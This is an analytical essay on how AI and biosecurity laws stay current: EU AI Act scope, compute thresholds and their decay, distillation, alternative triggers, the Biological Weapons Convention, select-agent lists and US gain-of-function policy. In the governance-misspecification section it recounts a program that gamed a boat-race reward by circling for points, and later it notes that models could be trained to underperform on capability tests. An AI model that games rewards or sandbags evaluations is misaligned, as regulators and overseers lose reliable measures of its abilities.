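The article mainly argues that rules based on intended uses would have missed models with no intended use, leaving the act severely outdated, and that rules aimed at those models brought them within its scope. It concludes that whether a provision is neutral matters less than whether it widens or narrows the law's coverage as technology changes. It also questions whether technology neutrality, a principle from telecommunications, suits AI, since larger and more autonomous models may be inherently riskier. Some of the act's neutral provisions look weak at anticipating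 such risks. For example, the duty to manage risk in high-risk systems extends only to "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

The point about scope is persuasive, but the act's broad scope may not come from technical specificity. The act covers the new models whatever their use, and it defines them mainly by function, meaning their generality and the range of tasks they can perform. The 10^25 figure then limits the stricter duties to a few models, so by the article's own test it narrows the law. The example is therefore much stronger evidence against regulating only uses than against wording that describes capabilities.

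The timing also weakens the argument. If legislators had finished in the summer of 2022, the act would have contained no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. Writing rules for a product already on the market is closer to catching up than to future-proofing, and it is not evidence of how well the act will work when the next unexpected development arrives.

The article describes the act as only potentially durable and warns that a deregulatory political climate may be the greatest threat. That warning has partly come true. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties are part of the act's original, use-based structure, and their neutral wording did not protect them from delay.

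Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from general-purpose AI. They argue that because these models have no shared purpose, a rule for all of them can be based on little except technical properties such as computing power, which makes it broad in scope but shallow in substance. They would regulate uses and impacts instead. That seems right for hiring or lending, where a regulator can inspect the employer or bank. It is less convincing for preventing pandemics, because someone trying to make a virus will not comply with a rule about use, and the model's developer may be the last person in the chain who will comply with regulation.

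### Neutrality between companies

A law can be neutral about technology and still assume that companies will divide the work in a certain way. In a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, Meyers and colleagues argue for "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favor one arrangement of suppliers over another without good reason. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, and both would have an interest in the outcome because they sell access to AI models made by other companies.

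Meyers and colleagues use telecommunications law as a cautionary example. The 2002 directive had a durable definition of a network, but it defined a communications "service" as one that consisted wholly or mainly of conveying signals. That fitted telephone companies, but internet calling services such as Skype ran on networks that belonged to others. Meyers and colleagues say these services fell outside the definition, so companies doing much the same job had different duties until the EU changed the law. However, in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that SkypeOut, Skype's paid feature for calling ordinary telephone numbers, did count as a communications service.

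The AI Act largely assumes a supply chain that runs from a model developer to a system provider to a business that uses the system. Real supply chains can involve more parties, as when a hospital buys an assistant from a startup that has adapted another firm's open model and runs it on a cloud platform. Meyers and colleagues say the act barely addresses platforms that host many models, even though they could be well placed to spot problems. Developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk also have no duty to monitor them after release comparable to the duty for models with systemic risk.

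The proposal is only partly neutral. It would allow the law to make one company primarily responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work. Once the product is on sale, it would require every company in the chain to share the information that others need to deal with incidents. This general duty could survive many changes in how companies organize themselves, but each company may still claim that another held the important information.

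Draft B has the same difficulty before a product is released. Its rule that "no one may release" a dangerous model is neutral about companies as well as technology. If one company publishes a model, another adapts it and a third hosts the result, the ban could apply to all three without specifying which of them has to run the tests.

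## Technical thresholds and why they go out of date

Under Draft A, it would be clear which of those three companies has to run the tests, because the first one trained the model and its own records show whether it used more than 10^26 operations. Legislators choose technical proxies for this kind of clarity. The drawback is that the law regulates the proxy, even after the number no longer has much to do with the danger.

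### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, compares this failure to one from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure than its place in the race. The program got its best scores by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the race. Safety researchers call the designer's real aim (win the race) the ideal specification, the aim the designer wrote down (collect points) the design specification, and the resulting behavior (driving in circles) the revealed specification.

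In law, the ideal specification is the rule's purpose, the design specification is its text, and the revealed specification is the rule as officials and courts apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when a rule relies on a proxy and its effects do not serve its purpose. An imperfect proxy can still make a good rule if people can follow it and officials can enforce it, as with a speed limit.

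The article's closest parallel to AI is US controls on supercomputer exports, which aimed to stop other countries from using the machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 set the threshold at 195. Computers made outside the US soon caught up, so American companies lost sales while the controls protected less and less. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000. The threshold had risen 436-fold in nine years, nearly doubling each year on average.

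By the late 1990s, anyone with enough ordinary computers could also link them into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Officials could change the limit as chips got faster, but no limit would have worked for clusters, because the measure applied to single machines. The government still kept using MTOPS until 2006.

Some rules are badly worded from the start. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a missile that would leave its orbital path before completing a full circle. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that its new law covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

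Vague wording can fail too. The US anti-hacking law that defines "computer" very broadly also prohibits accessing one "without authorization". Read literally, this made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. The article recommends using as few proxies as possible and stating the rule's purpose beside each one, though it acknowledges there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work.

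### What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is based on the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed of the computers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, another LawAI article, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, roughly 10,000 chips would take a year to reach 10^26 operations.

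Laws differ on which operations count. Most of the computing has traditionally gone into pre-training, when the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Developers then improve the model in "post-training", for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The EU's AI Act counts all computing meant to enhance the model before deployment, including computing used to generate artificial training data. California and New York count the original training run and later modifications, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

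Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They point out that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model. In 2024, excluding later training made little difference. But in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many observers expected that share to grow.

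Ball and Ramakrishnan also list awkward cases. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a law has to say whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all its later use might count as training. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a model below the threshold. Each case could sensibly be handled in several ways, so two states with the same number in their statutes could apply it differently.

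### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Both numbers reflect where the leading models stood in 2023 and 2024, not a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that nothing in the research literature singled out models above 10^26 as particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. The EU chose 10^25 to include the most advanced existing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26, about five times the compute used for GPT-4, to cover the next generation. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, but California and New York adopted the same number later that year.

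The order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the part most relevant to pandemics. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this threshold made sense. Specialized biological tools need roughly 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them may cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there is less evidence that more compute makes them more capable. Officials may also struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

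Heim and Koessler report that, as of July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially been reported above 10^25, and outside estimates added GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Those counts are now out of date. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and if that growth continued, the largest training runs in October 2026 would use about 23 times as much compute as those of July 2024. That would take the leading models well past 10^26 and make 10^25 fairly ordinary. Any current count would also have to rely partly on estimates, because many developers do not publish their figures.

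The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly, as lower thresholds show. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 did by the time the article appeared. The number of companies grows more slowly, since one company can train many models. In 2025, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution estimated in the episode *The RAISE Act* that New York's bill would apply to between a high single-digit and a low double-digit number of companies.

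### How fast a threshold decays

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. After two years, it will take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations if r is 3, or about 2.8 × 10^24 if r is 6.

| Annual fall in compute needed | After two years | After five years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
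|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | About 10^24 | 30 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 15 months |

The slowest rate comes from research cited by LawAI, which estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The other two rates are assumptions. The true rate is uncertain because it depends on which measure of performance researchers hold fixed, and progress may differ between tasks. An average can also hide a sudden jump from a better method. A rate for pre-training leaves out improvements made afterwards, which LawAI says can be equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Differences between the rates compound, so after five years the fastest and slowest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of about 75.

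The price of computing falls as well. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, counting only the final training run and assuming cheap chip rental. They also cite research showing that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $36 million after two years and $13 million after five. If the compute needed to reach the same capability also fell by two-thirds each year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $4 million after two years.

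A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow. More developers can afford to cross it, including those with harmless projects, while models below it gain abilities that once required far more compute. Raising Draft A's threshold to 10^27 would spare the climate modelers but miss even more of the capable smaller models. Lowering it to 10^25 would catch more of those models but also more harmless projects. Dean Ball made a similar point in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). He argued that if legislators keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities, and if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

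One proposed solution is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could refer to 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency. But researchers have no agreed way to calculate this, so the threshold would depend on uncertain estimates of how fast algorithms improve.

### New York's distillation clause

Distillation also makes compute thresholds less reliable. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model can acquire similar abilities with far less compute. A threshold that covers the large model may therefore not cover the small one.

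New York's original RAISE bill tried to close this gap. The version that the legislature passed, published by the New York State Senate, counted a model as a frontier model if a developer either trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million or distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation clause covered models well below the 10^26 threshold.

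The patch also had gaps. It covered a model distilled from one above the main threshold, but not a model distilled from that distilled model. The New York State Senate's first print of the bill defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique". A developer that used a large model to grade a small model's answers, and then trained the small one by reinforcement learning, might have argued that this was not distillation.

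The bill also applied only to "large developers". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that these had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A startup that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause therefore seems to have mattered mainly for smaller models from companies the bill already covered. It was still useful, because those companies release many small models, but it did little about cheap copies made by outsiders.

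Amendments later aligned New York's definition with California's, which has no distillation clause. Keeping the clause would have required officials to know where a model's training data came from as well as how much computing it used. Chip rental bills can help establish the amount of computing but not the source of the data.

### Computing power spent at run time

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained through reinforcement learning that performs better on many tasks when given more time and computing power. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think California's SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. By the time they wrote in July 2025, nearly all the other leading companies had copied the approach.

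A developer can use less computing power for training and more for each answer, and a count of training operations won't reflect the change. It will also miss a system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel, each well below the threshold. These developments are more like the arrival of computer clusters than of faster chips, because they can add capability that the threshold doesn't measure.

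Adding run-time computing to the count would not solve the problem. Running a popular chatbot can take several orders of magnitude more computing than training it did, so the count would measure popularity. A law could instead count the computing used for a single answer, but developers rarely publish that figure, and users can often increase it by asking for more attempts.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thought that the EU would have to stretch the words "used for" quite far to count these gains as part of the computation used for training. He also noted that the AI Act regulates "models", which was a reasonable word when legislators wrote it, but systems and agents built from models may now pose greater risk.

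Caputo made the stronger claim that pre-training itself might be reaching its limits. He pointed to reports that large training runs had disappointed several companies, and to the limited supply of text, but acknowledged that experts disagreed. The threshold has a problem either way, because training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability when much of that capability comes from something else, even if larger training runs continue to help.

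Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They wrote in 2024 that pre-training might become less important, but they expected the change to be gradual and doubted that later enhancements would let a model skip several generations. Companies adopted o1's methods so quickly that the change seems less gradual than they expected, though this does not show that small models have overtaken the largest ones in general.

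### The case for a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that a threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and that no other measure currently does this as well. Tests of those models would then determine what precautions each developer must take.

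Training compute has advantages as a legal threshold. Developers can calculate this single number from a model's design or their hardware records, and because they plan expensive training runs in advance, they know roughly what it will be before they start. A law can therefore require good security during training, when thieves might already want to steal the model. Companies that rent out chips can help check the figure without learning how the model works.

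The threshold is also hard to evade without drawbacks. With a given design and training method, a developer that stops just short of 10^26 operations gets a less capable model than it would by training further. A threshold based on a known test would be easier to evade, because the developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability. Hiding a large training run would also be risky. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it.

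Transformer also argues that abolishing the threshold would hurt startups. If a law required every developer to test directly for dangerous capabilities, small companies would have to pay for thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly don't have those capabilities. With a threshold, the cost falls mainly on companies that can already afford a huge training run.

Other regulators use filters in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that size. The AI Act also lets the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

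Ball objected in Hyperdimensional that compute is a cost, so companies want to use less of it even without regulation. Banks usually want to grow, and a rule for large banks discourages that, but a compute threshold gives AI developers another reason to cut compute, which they already want to do. Heim and Koessler answer that better algorithms are ordinary progress, not evasion. That distinction is fair to the companies, but a dangerous model below the threshold is just as dangerous to the public whether it got there through progress or evasion.

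The filter argument is strongest against the charge of over-inclusion. If crossing the threshold leads only to a report and some tests, the developer of a harmless climate model loses some time and money but can still release it. The argument is weaker against under-inclusion, because a model that the filter misses may never be tested.

The best reply is that if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, testing those models can warn the government before the abilities spread. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that first appears at 10^26 operations would come within reach of developers using 10^25 in about two years. If it falls sixfold, that would take about 15 months. A government could use that time to improve its defenses or write a more precise rule. Transformer defends thresholds only for this early stage and leaves open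 whether they should later rise or fall.

The warning depends on the largest models being the first to acquire a dangerous ability. That is a reasonable expectation for general-purpose models, though o1-mini weakens it somewhat. It is much less safe for specialized biological models, which need less compute and might acquire a dangerous ability that no general model has shown. This is a serious gap for Draft A's purpose.

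### Triggers based on capability, spending and the developer

Every alternative trigger has weaknesses of its own.

| Trigger | When officials can apply it | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Missing capable models that take little compute |
| Dangerous capability | Usually after training | Developers avoid testing or manipulate the results |
| Spending on a model | Before training | Missing more capable models as costs fall |
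| Developer's research budget | Before or during the year | Missing small companies with dangerous models |
| Developer's revenue | After the previous year ends | Missing wealthy developers with few sales |

A capability trigger is closest to the law's goal. A legislature worried about pandemics could regulate any model that gives substantial help in making a dangerous virus, whatever the model's size. But developers usually cannot tell whether a model gives such help until they have trained it, and researchers have no standard test for it. Testing for help with biological weapons requires scarce expertise and sometimes secret information. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one, because a better prompt might reveal the ability later.

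Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look. That would be especially damaging now, because the public relies heavily on these companies to discover what their models can do. Publishing a fixed test creates a related problem. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) describe how whole development pipelines now revolve around standardized tests and audits, and warn that such measures degrade once developers optimize for them. They think the usual response, building a better test, treats a general problem as a series of local ones.

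A spending trigger is easier to administer. California's legislators added the $100 million test to SB 1047's compute threshold so that the law would not reach ordinary developers as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the spending test was stricter from the start. At the rate of price decline they cite, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^26 operations after five years. The spending test works like a compute threshold that rises as prices fall. It spares smaller developers, but it also exempts increasingly capable models and rewards whoever trains them most cheaply.

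Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect the leading companies to change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. They compare this approach to financial regulation, where a bank's duties can depend on its size because its products change quickly.

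This approach can also cover dangers that no single model creates. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. A threshold applied to each model separately could miss the danger of using the two together.

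The obvious weakness of the $1 billion trigger is that it would miss a small company with a dangerous model, such as a startup that spends $20 million on a virus-design tool. A larger budget might not bring the startup within the law either, because the sample text covers only work on models that have a wide range of intellectual abilities and are trained on "extensive, diverse datasets". The text also mentions deep neural networks, though it allows for comparable designs. The trigger therefore replaces computing with spending as the main measurement, but its definition of AI research still contains assumptions about the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that the trigger should be the only kind of AI regulation, and they explicitly leave narrow systems aside.

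California and New York use revenue to decide which frontier developers owe the heavier duties. New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Revenue is easy to check, and California's law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a business to avoid the test by dividing itself. But investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells much. A company could spend $2 billion on research and still have too little revenue to count as large. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover that company.

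The revenue test also applies on top of the compute threshold. As Gluck explains, a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, which requires a model above 10^26 operations. A rich company with a dangerous model below that number is therefore not covered, and a poorer company above it avoids the heavier duties. Requiring both tests reduces the burden on harmless developers, but it also gives developers of dangerous models two ways to avoid the heavier duties.

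Joining a compute threshold and a capability test with "or" brings more models under the law. The EU does something like this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. According to Transformer, some versions of SB 1047 likewise covered models with capabilities similar to those above the compute threshold. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge", but it would help with distilled models, efficient training and reasoning at run time. However, someone would have to judge whether a model trained with less compute is as capable as one above the threshold, and legislators had adopted the threshold largely to avoid such judgments.

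## Laws on biological weapons and dangerous pathogens

Lawmakers have tried to prevent epidemics for much longer than they have regulated AI by the number of operations used in training, and they have written very different kinds of rules to address the same danger. The main treaty on biological weapons, from 1972, names no diseases. US law adds a list of dangerous agents, a smallpox statute that depends partly on genetic similarity, and, since 2025, rules about what an experiment might produce.

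### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and entered into force on March 26, 1975, according to *Biological Weapons*, a page from the UN disarmament center UNRCPD. Article I contains the treaty's main promise, and each phrase rules out a possible excuse for breaking it.

| Phrase in Article I | What it does |
|---|---|
| "never in any circumstances" | Rules out exceptions for war, self-defense or retaliation |
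| "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" | Bans preparation for an attack, where the 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only use |
| "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" | Covers germs and the poisons that living things make, without listing either |
| "whatever their origin or method of production" | Makes it irrelevant whether an agent came from nature or a laboratory |
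| "of types and in quantities" | Lets a state hold a little of something that it could not justify holding by the ton |
| "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | Makes legality depend on the reason for holding the agent |

A second paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

Lawyers call the last two phrases in the table the general purpose criterion. It bans agents according to why a state holds them, not by name. "Prophylactic" purposes are those that prevent disease, such as making a vaccine, and "protective" ones include testing masks and detectors. A state may therefore keep smallpox virus for vaccine research but not to infect an enemy. Quantity is evidence of purpose. A few milligrams of a toxin might be enough to develop an antidote, so a warehouse full of it would be hard to justify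 as peaceful.

*The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the treaty does not define the items it prohibits. This omission helps explain why the treaty has lasted, though it would be a serious defect in a licensing statute. A ban on named organisms would have left every later one legal until the parties amended the text.

Article I has gaps. It doesn't mention use, and the parties didn't formally agree until 1996 that using biological weapons would violate it. It also doesn't mention research, so the ban begins where research turns into development, and nobody has defined exactly where that happens.

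### New biology under the same words

Later in 1972, researchers reported the first recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The treaty did not mention this technique, but nothing in its wording excluded it from coverage.

The parties have confirmed this at review conferences, held roughly every five years, where they adopt shared understandings by consensus. In 1980 they declared Article I comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments. They named genetic engineering in 1986 and added applications of genome studies in 1996. In 2006 they agreed that the article covers artificially altered agents and their components, whether these affect people, animals or plants. These declarations did not change the text of Article I. They made it harder for a government to claim that the treaty did not cover a modern organism, although that claim would probably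 have failed under the text alone.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took the opposite approach in the same decade and wrote its laboratory safety guidelines around one technique, recombinant DNA. It later widened them to include synthetic genetic material. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), the current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft policy would also cover natural agents that cause disease in people, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease). A deadly virus that nobody has modified is therefore outside the current guidelines, although other rules might apply to it.

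Even so, the guidelines lasted nearly 50 years. A text tied to a technique can last that long if an agency keeps revising it, but the revisions did not extend the guidelines to dangers unrelated to the technique.

### A durable ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, but it ran a huge secret weapons program after the treaty took effect. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992. Senator Edward Kennedy told Congress that Soviet engineers had used genetic engineering to make anthrax, Ebola and smallpox more lethal. The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008), a legal opinion on the smallpox statute, quotes his remarks.

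No plausible reading of Article I allowed the Soviet program, so the failure was in enforcement rather than wording. The treaty has no inspectors and no system for verifying compliance. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The purpose test also makes verification harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but a tank for growing bacteria looks much the same whether its owner wants a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would have to infer the purpose from evidence such as quantities, records and the owner's explanations. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* says that assessments of compliance rest partly on how people interpret and apply the general purpose criterion, and that some cases remain unclear.

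Article X of the treaty has a similar problem. It obliges the parties to cooperate on peaceful biology, but *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of how states carry this out, finds that each state decides for itself what counts as compliance. The study attributes this to the lack of a protocol and institutional support.

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The subject returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group first met in March 2023, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

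The talks have since come close to agreement on a text, though not on a verification system. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a report by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes the session that ended on August 21, 2026. The treaty's support unit calculated that 93.5% of the draft was marked green, meaning delegates had agreed to it, or yellow. But the section on verification concerned what future discussions might cover, so even an agreement in December would probably start talks about verification rather than inspections.

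The working group has only five working days left in December before its mandate expires, and the next review conference is in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. Moving there might help with investigating alleged attacks, but the protocol bans only the use of weapons, so it would not cover a secret stockpile.

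### What a list gives a laboratory

Congress has used several kinds of definition in one chapter of criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Biological Weapons* (2017) contains a general prohibition in section 175, an offense involving "select agents" in section 175b, and an offense involving smallpox in section 175c. The general prohibition brings the treaty's purpose test into US law.

The select agents are pathogens and toxins that, according to the regulation, "have the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Congress left the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to decide which agents to list, and the Department of Agriculture lists agents that threaten animals and plants. Under a 2002 statute, HHS must consider factors such as how contagious an agent is and whether treatments exist, and must review its list at least every two years. The list can therefore change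 while the statute's criteria stay the same.

With a list of pathogens, a laboratory manager can check the freezer's contents and know whether the laboratory must register, without anyone having to predict an outbreak or examine motives. An inspector can make the same check, and a prosecutor can charge someone for unauthorized possession without proving a plan to attack. Under the purpose test alone, a vaccine laboratory could be confident that it was acting legally, but the government wouldn't know which laboratories to visit.

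But these duties don't apply to unlisted agents, no matter how dangerous they are. HHS can add agents to the list between reviews, as it did in 2021 with certain laboratory-made hybrids of SARS viruses, but only after someone recognizes the danger.

A list also reflects the purpose of whoever compiled it. The Justice Department noted that in 2008 monkeypox was a select agent but was not on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) list of bioterrorism agents. The two lists may still be consistent, because the select agent list governs who may possess an agent, while the CDC list ranks threats to national security. But a statute that borrowed the wrong list could cover quite different laboratories from those intended.

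### Smallpox and the 85 percent test

In 2004 Congress made it a crime to knowingly make, possess or use variola, the virus that causes smallpox, without authority from HHS. The minimum sentence is 25 years. The law defines variola as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or "any derivative of the variola major virus" that has more than 85% of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor, the two forms of the virus.

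The 85% figure is a technical proxy, like Draft A's 10^26 operations, but it is less exact than it looks because the statute does not specify how to compare two sets of genes. HHS told the Justice Department that scientists had not agreed on how to interpret such comparisons. By at least one method, several related animal viruses might exceed 85%, including vaccinia, which manufacturers used to make the smallpox vaccine. On the broadest reading, the statute could have made it a crime for doctors to give that vaccine.

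A federal biosecurity advisory board had recommended repeal in 2006. It argued that science did not allow a meaningful definition of an agent "based solely on sequence homology" (similarity between genetic sequences).

In July 2008 the Justice Department avoided the numerical question by interpreting the word "derivative". It concluded that a derivative was something people had made from variola major or its components, so natural relatives such as vaccinia fell outside the definition whatever their percentage. The department relied on dictionaries, on another statute that encouraged vaccine production and on the rule that doubts about a criminal law favor the accused. It also relied on the act's purpose clause, which was about combating weapons that could cause widespread harm and had no legitimate private use, neither of which was true of vaccinia.

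This example modestly supports LawAI's advice to state a rule's purpose beside each proxy. The purpose clause mattered to the department's conclusion, but it was one argument among several. The department also conceded that the broader reading was not unreasonable, and a court could disagree with its opinion.

The department had no difficulty with the phrase about a virus that can cause human smallpox. The numerical part of the definition caused trouble because it depended on a measurement that scientists had not standardized. Legislators who choose a number for clarity can get less clarity than they expect, as the disputes over which training operations to count also suggest.

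### From named agents to outcomes

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters say it can help scientists recognize threats and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that a modified virus will escape. The Convention's purpose test does little to prevent an escape because the researchers have peaceful purposes, yet an accidental pandemic would be as deadly as a deliberate one. US policy has therefore focused on what an experiment might produce.

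The Biden administration's 2024 policy combined the two approaches, using both groups of named or classified agents and types of experimental outcome. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than the previous year's proposal.

Experts received the policy fairly warmly. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter controls, gave it an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" in many ways. Scientists who worried about impeding useful research, such as the biosafety specialist Gigi Gronvall, were also largely optimistic.

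The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5 President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" without listing agents. The definition covers research that "could result in significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible, making a vaccine less effective against it and recreating an extinct agent. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* traces most of these outcomes to a 2004 report. The order extended them to any infectious agent or toxin.

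Researchers quickly complained that the wording of the new rules was vague and too broad, and feared that it could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to a summary of expert reactions by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch cautiously supported the rules.

The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, and they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order. Meanwhile, the government suspended research under the order's broad definition. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a republished Chinese report on the dispute, says officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

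### The 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) describes its new policy as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that could "potentially" produce such an outcome is still eligible for funding, but only after an independent body confirms that it doesn't meet the definition of banned research.

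The difference between "substantial risk" and "potential" matters a great deal. The policy defines an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. It does not specify when a risk becomes substantial. Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance that an experiment will make a bacterium spread more easily. That is probably enough to require a review, but the researcher cannot tell from the text whether it is enough for a ban.

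The other half of the test is also open to interpretation. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes microorganisms that spoil food or damage equipment, so the test is narrowed mainly by the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can involve health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which gives some idea of scale, but another is trade losses in an important farm commodity. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, but it doesn't specify how much benefit would offset how much danger.

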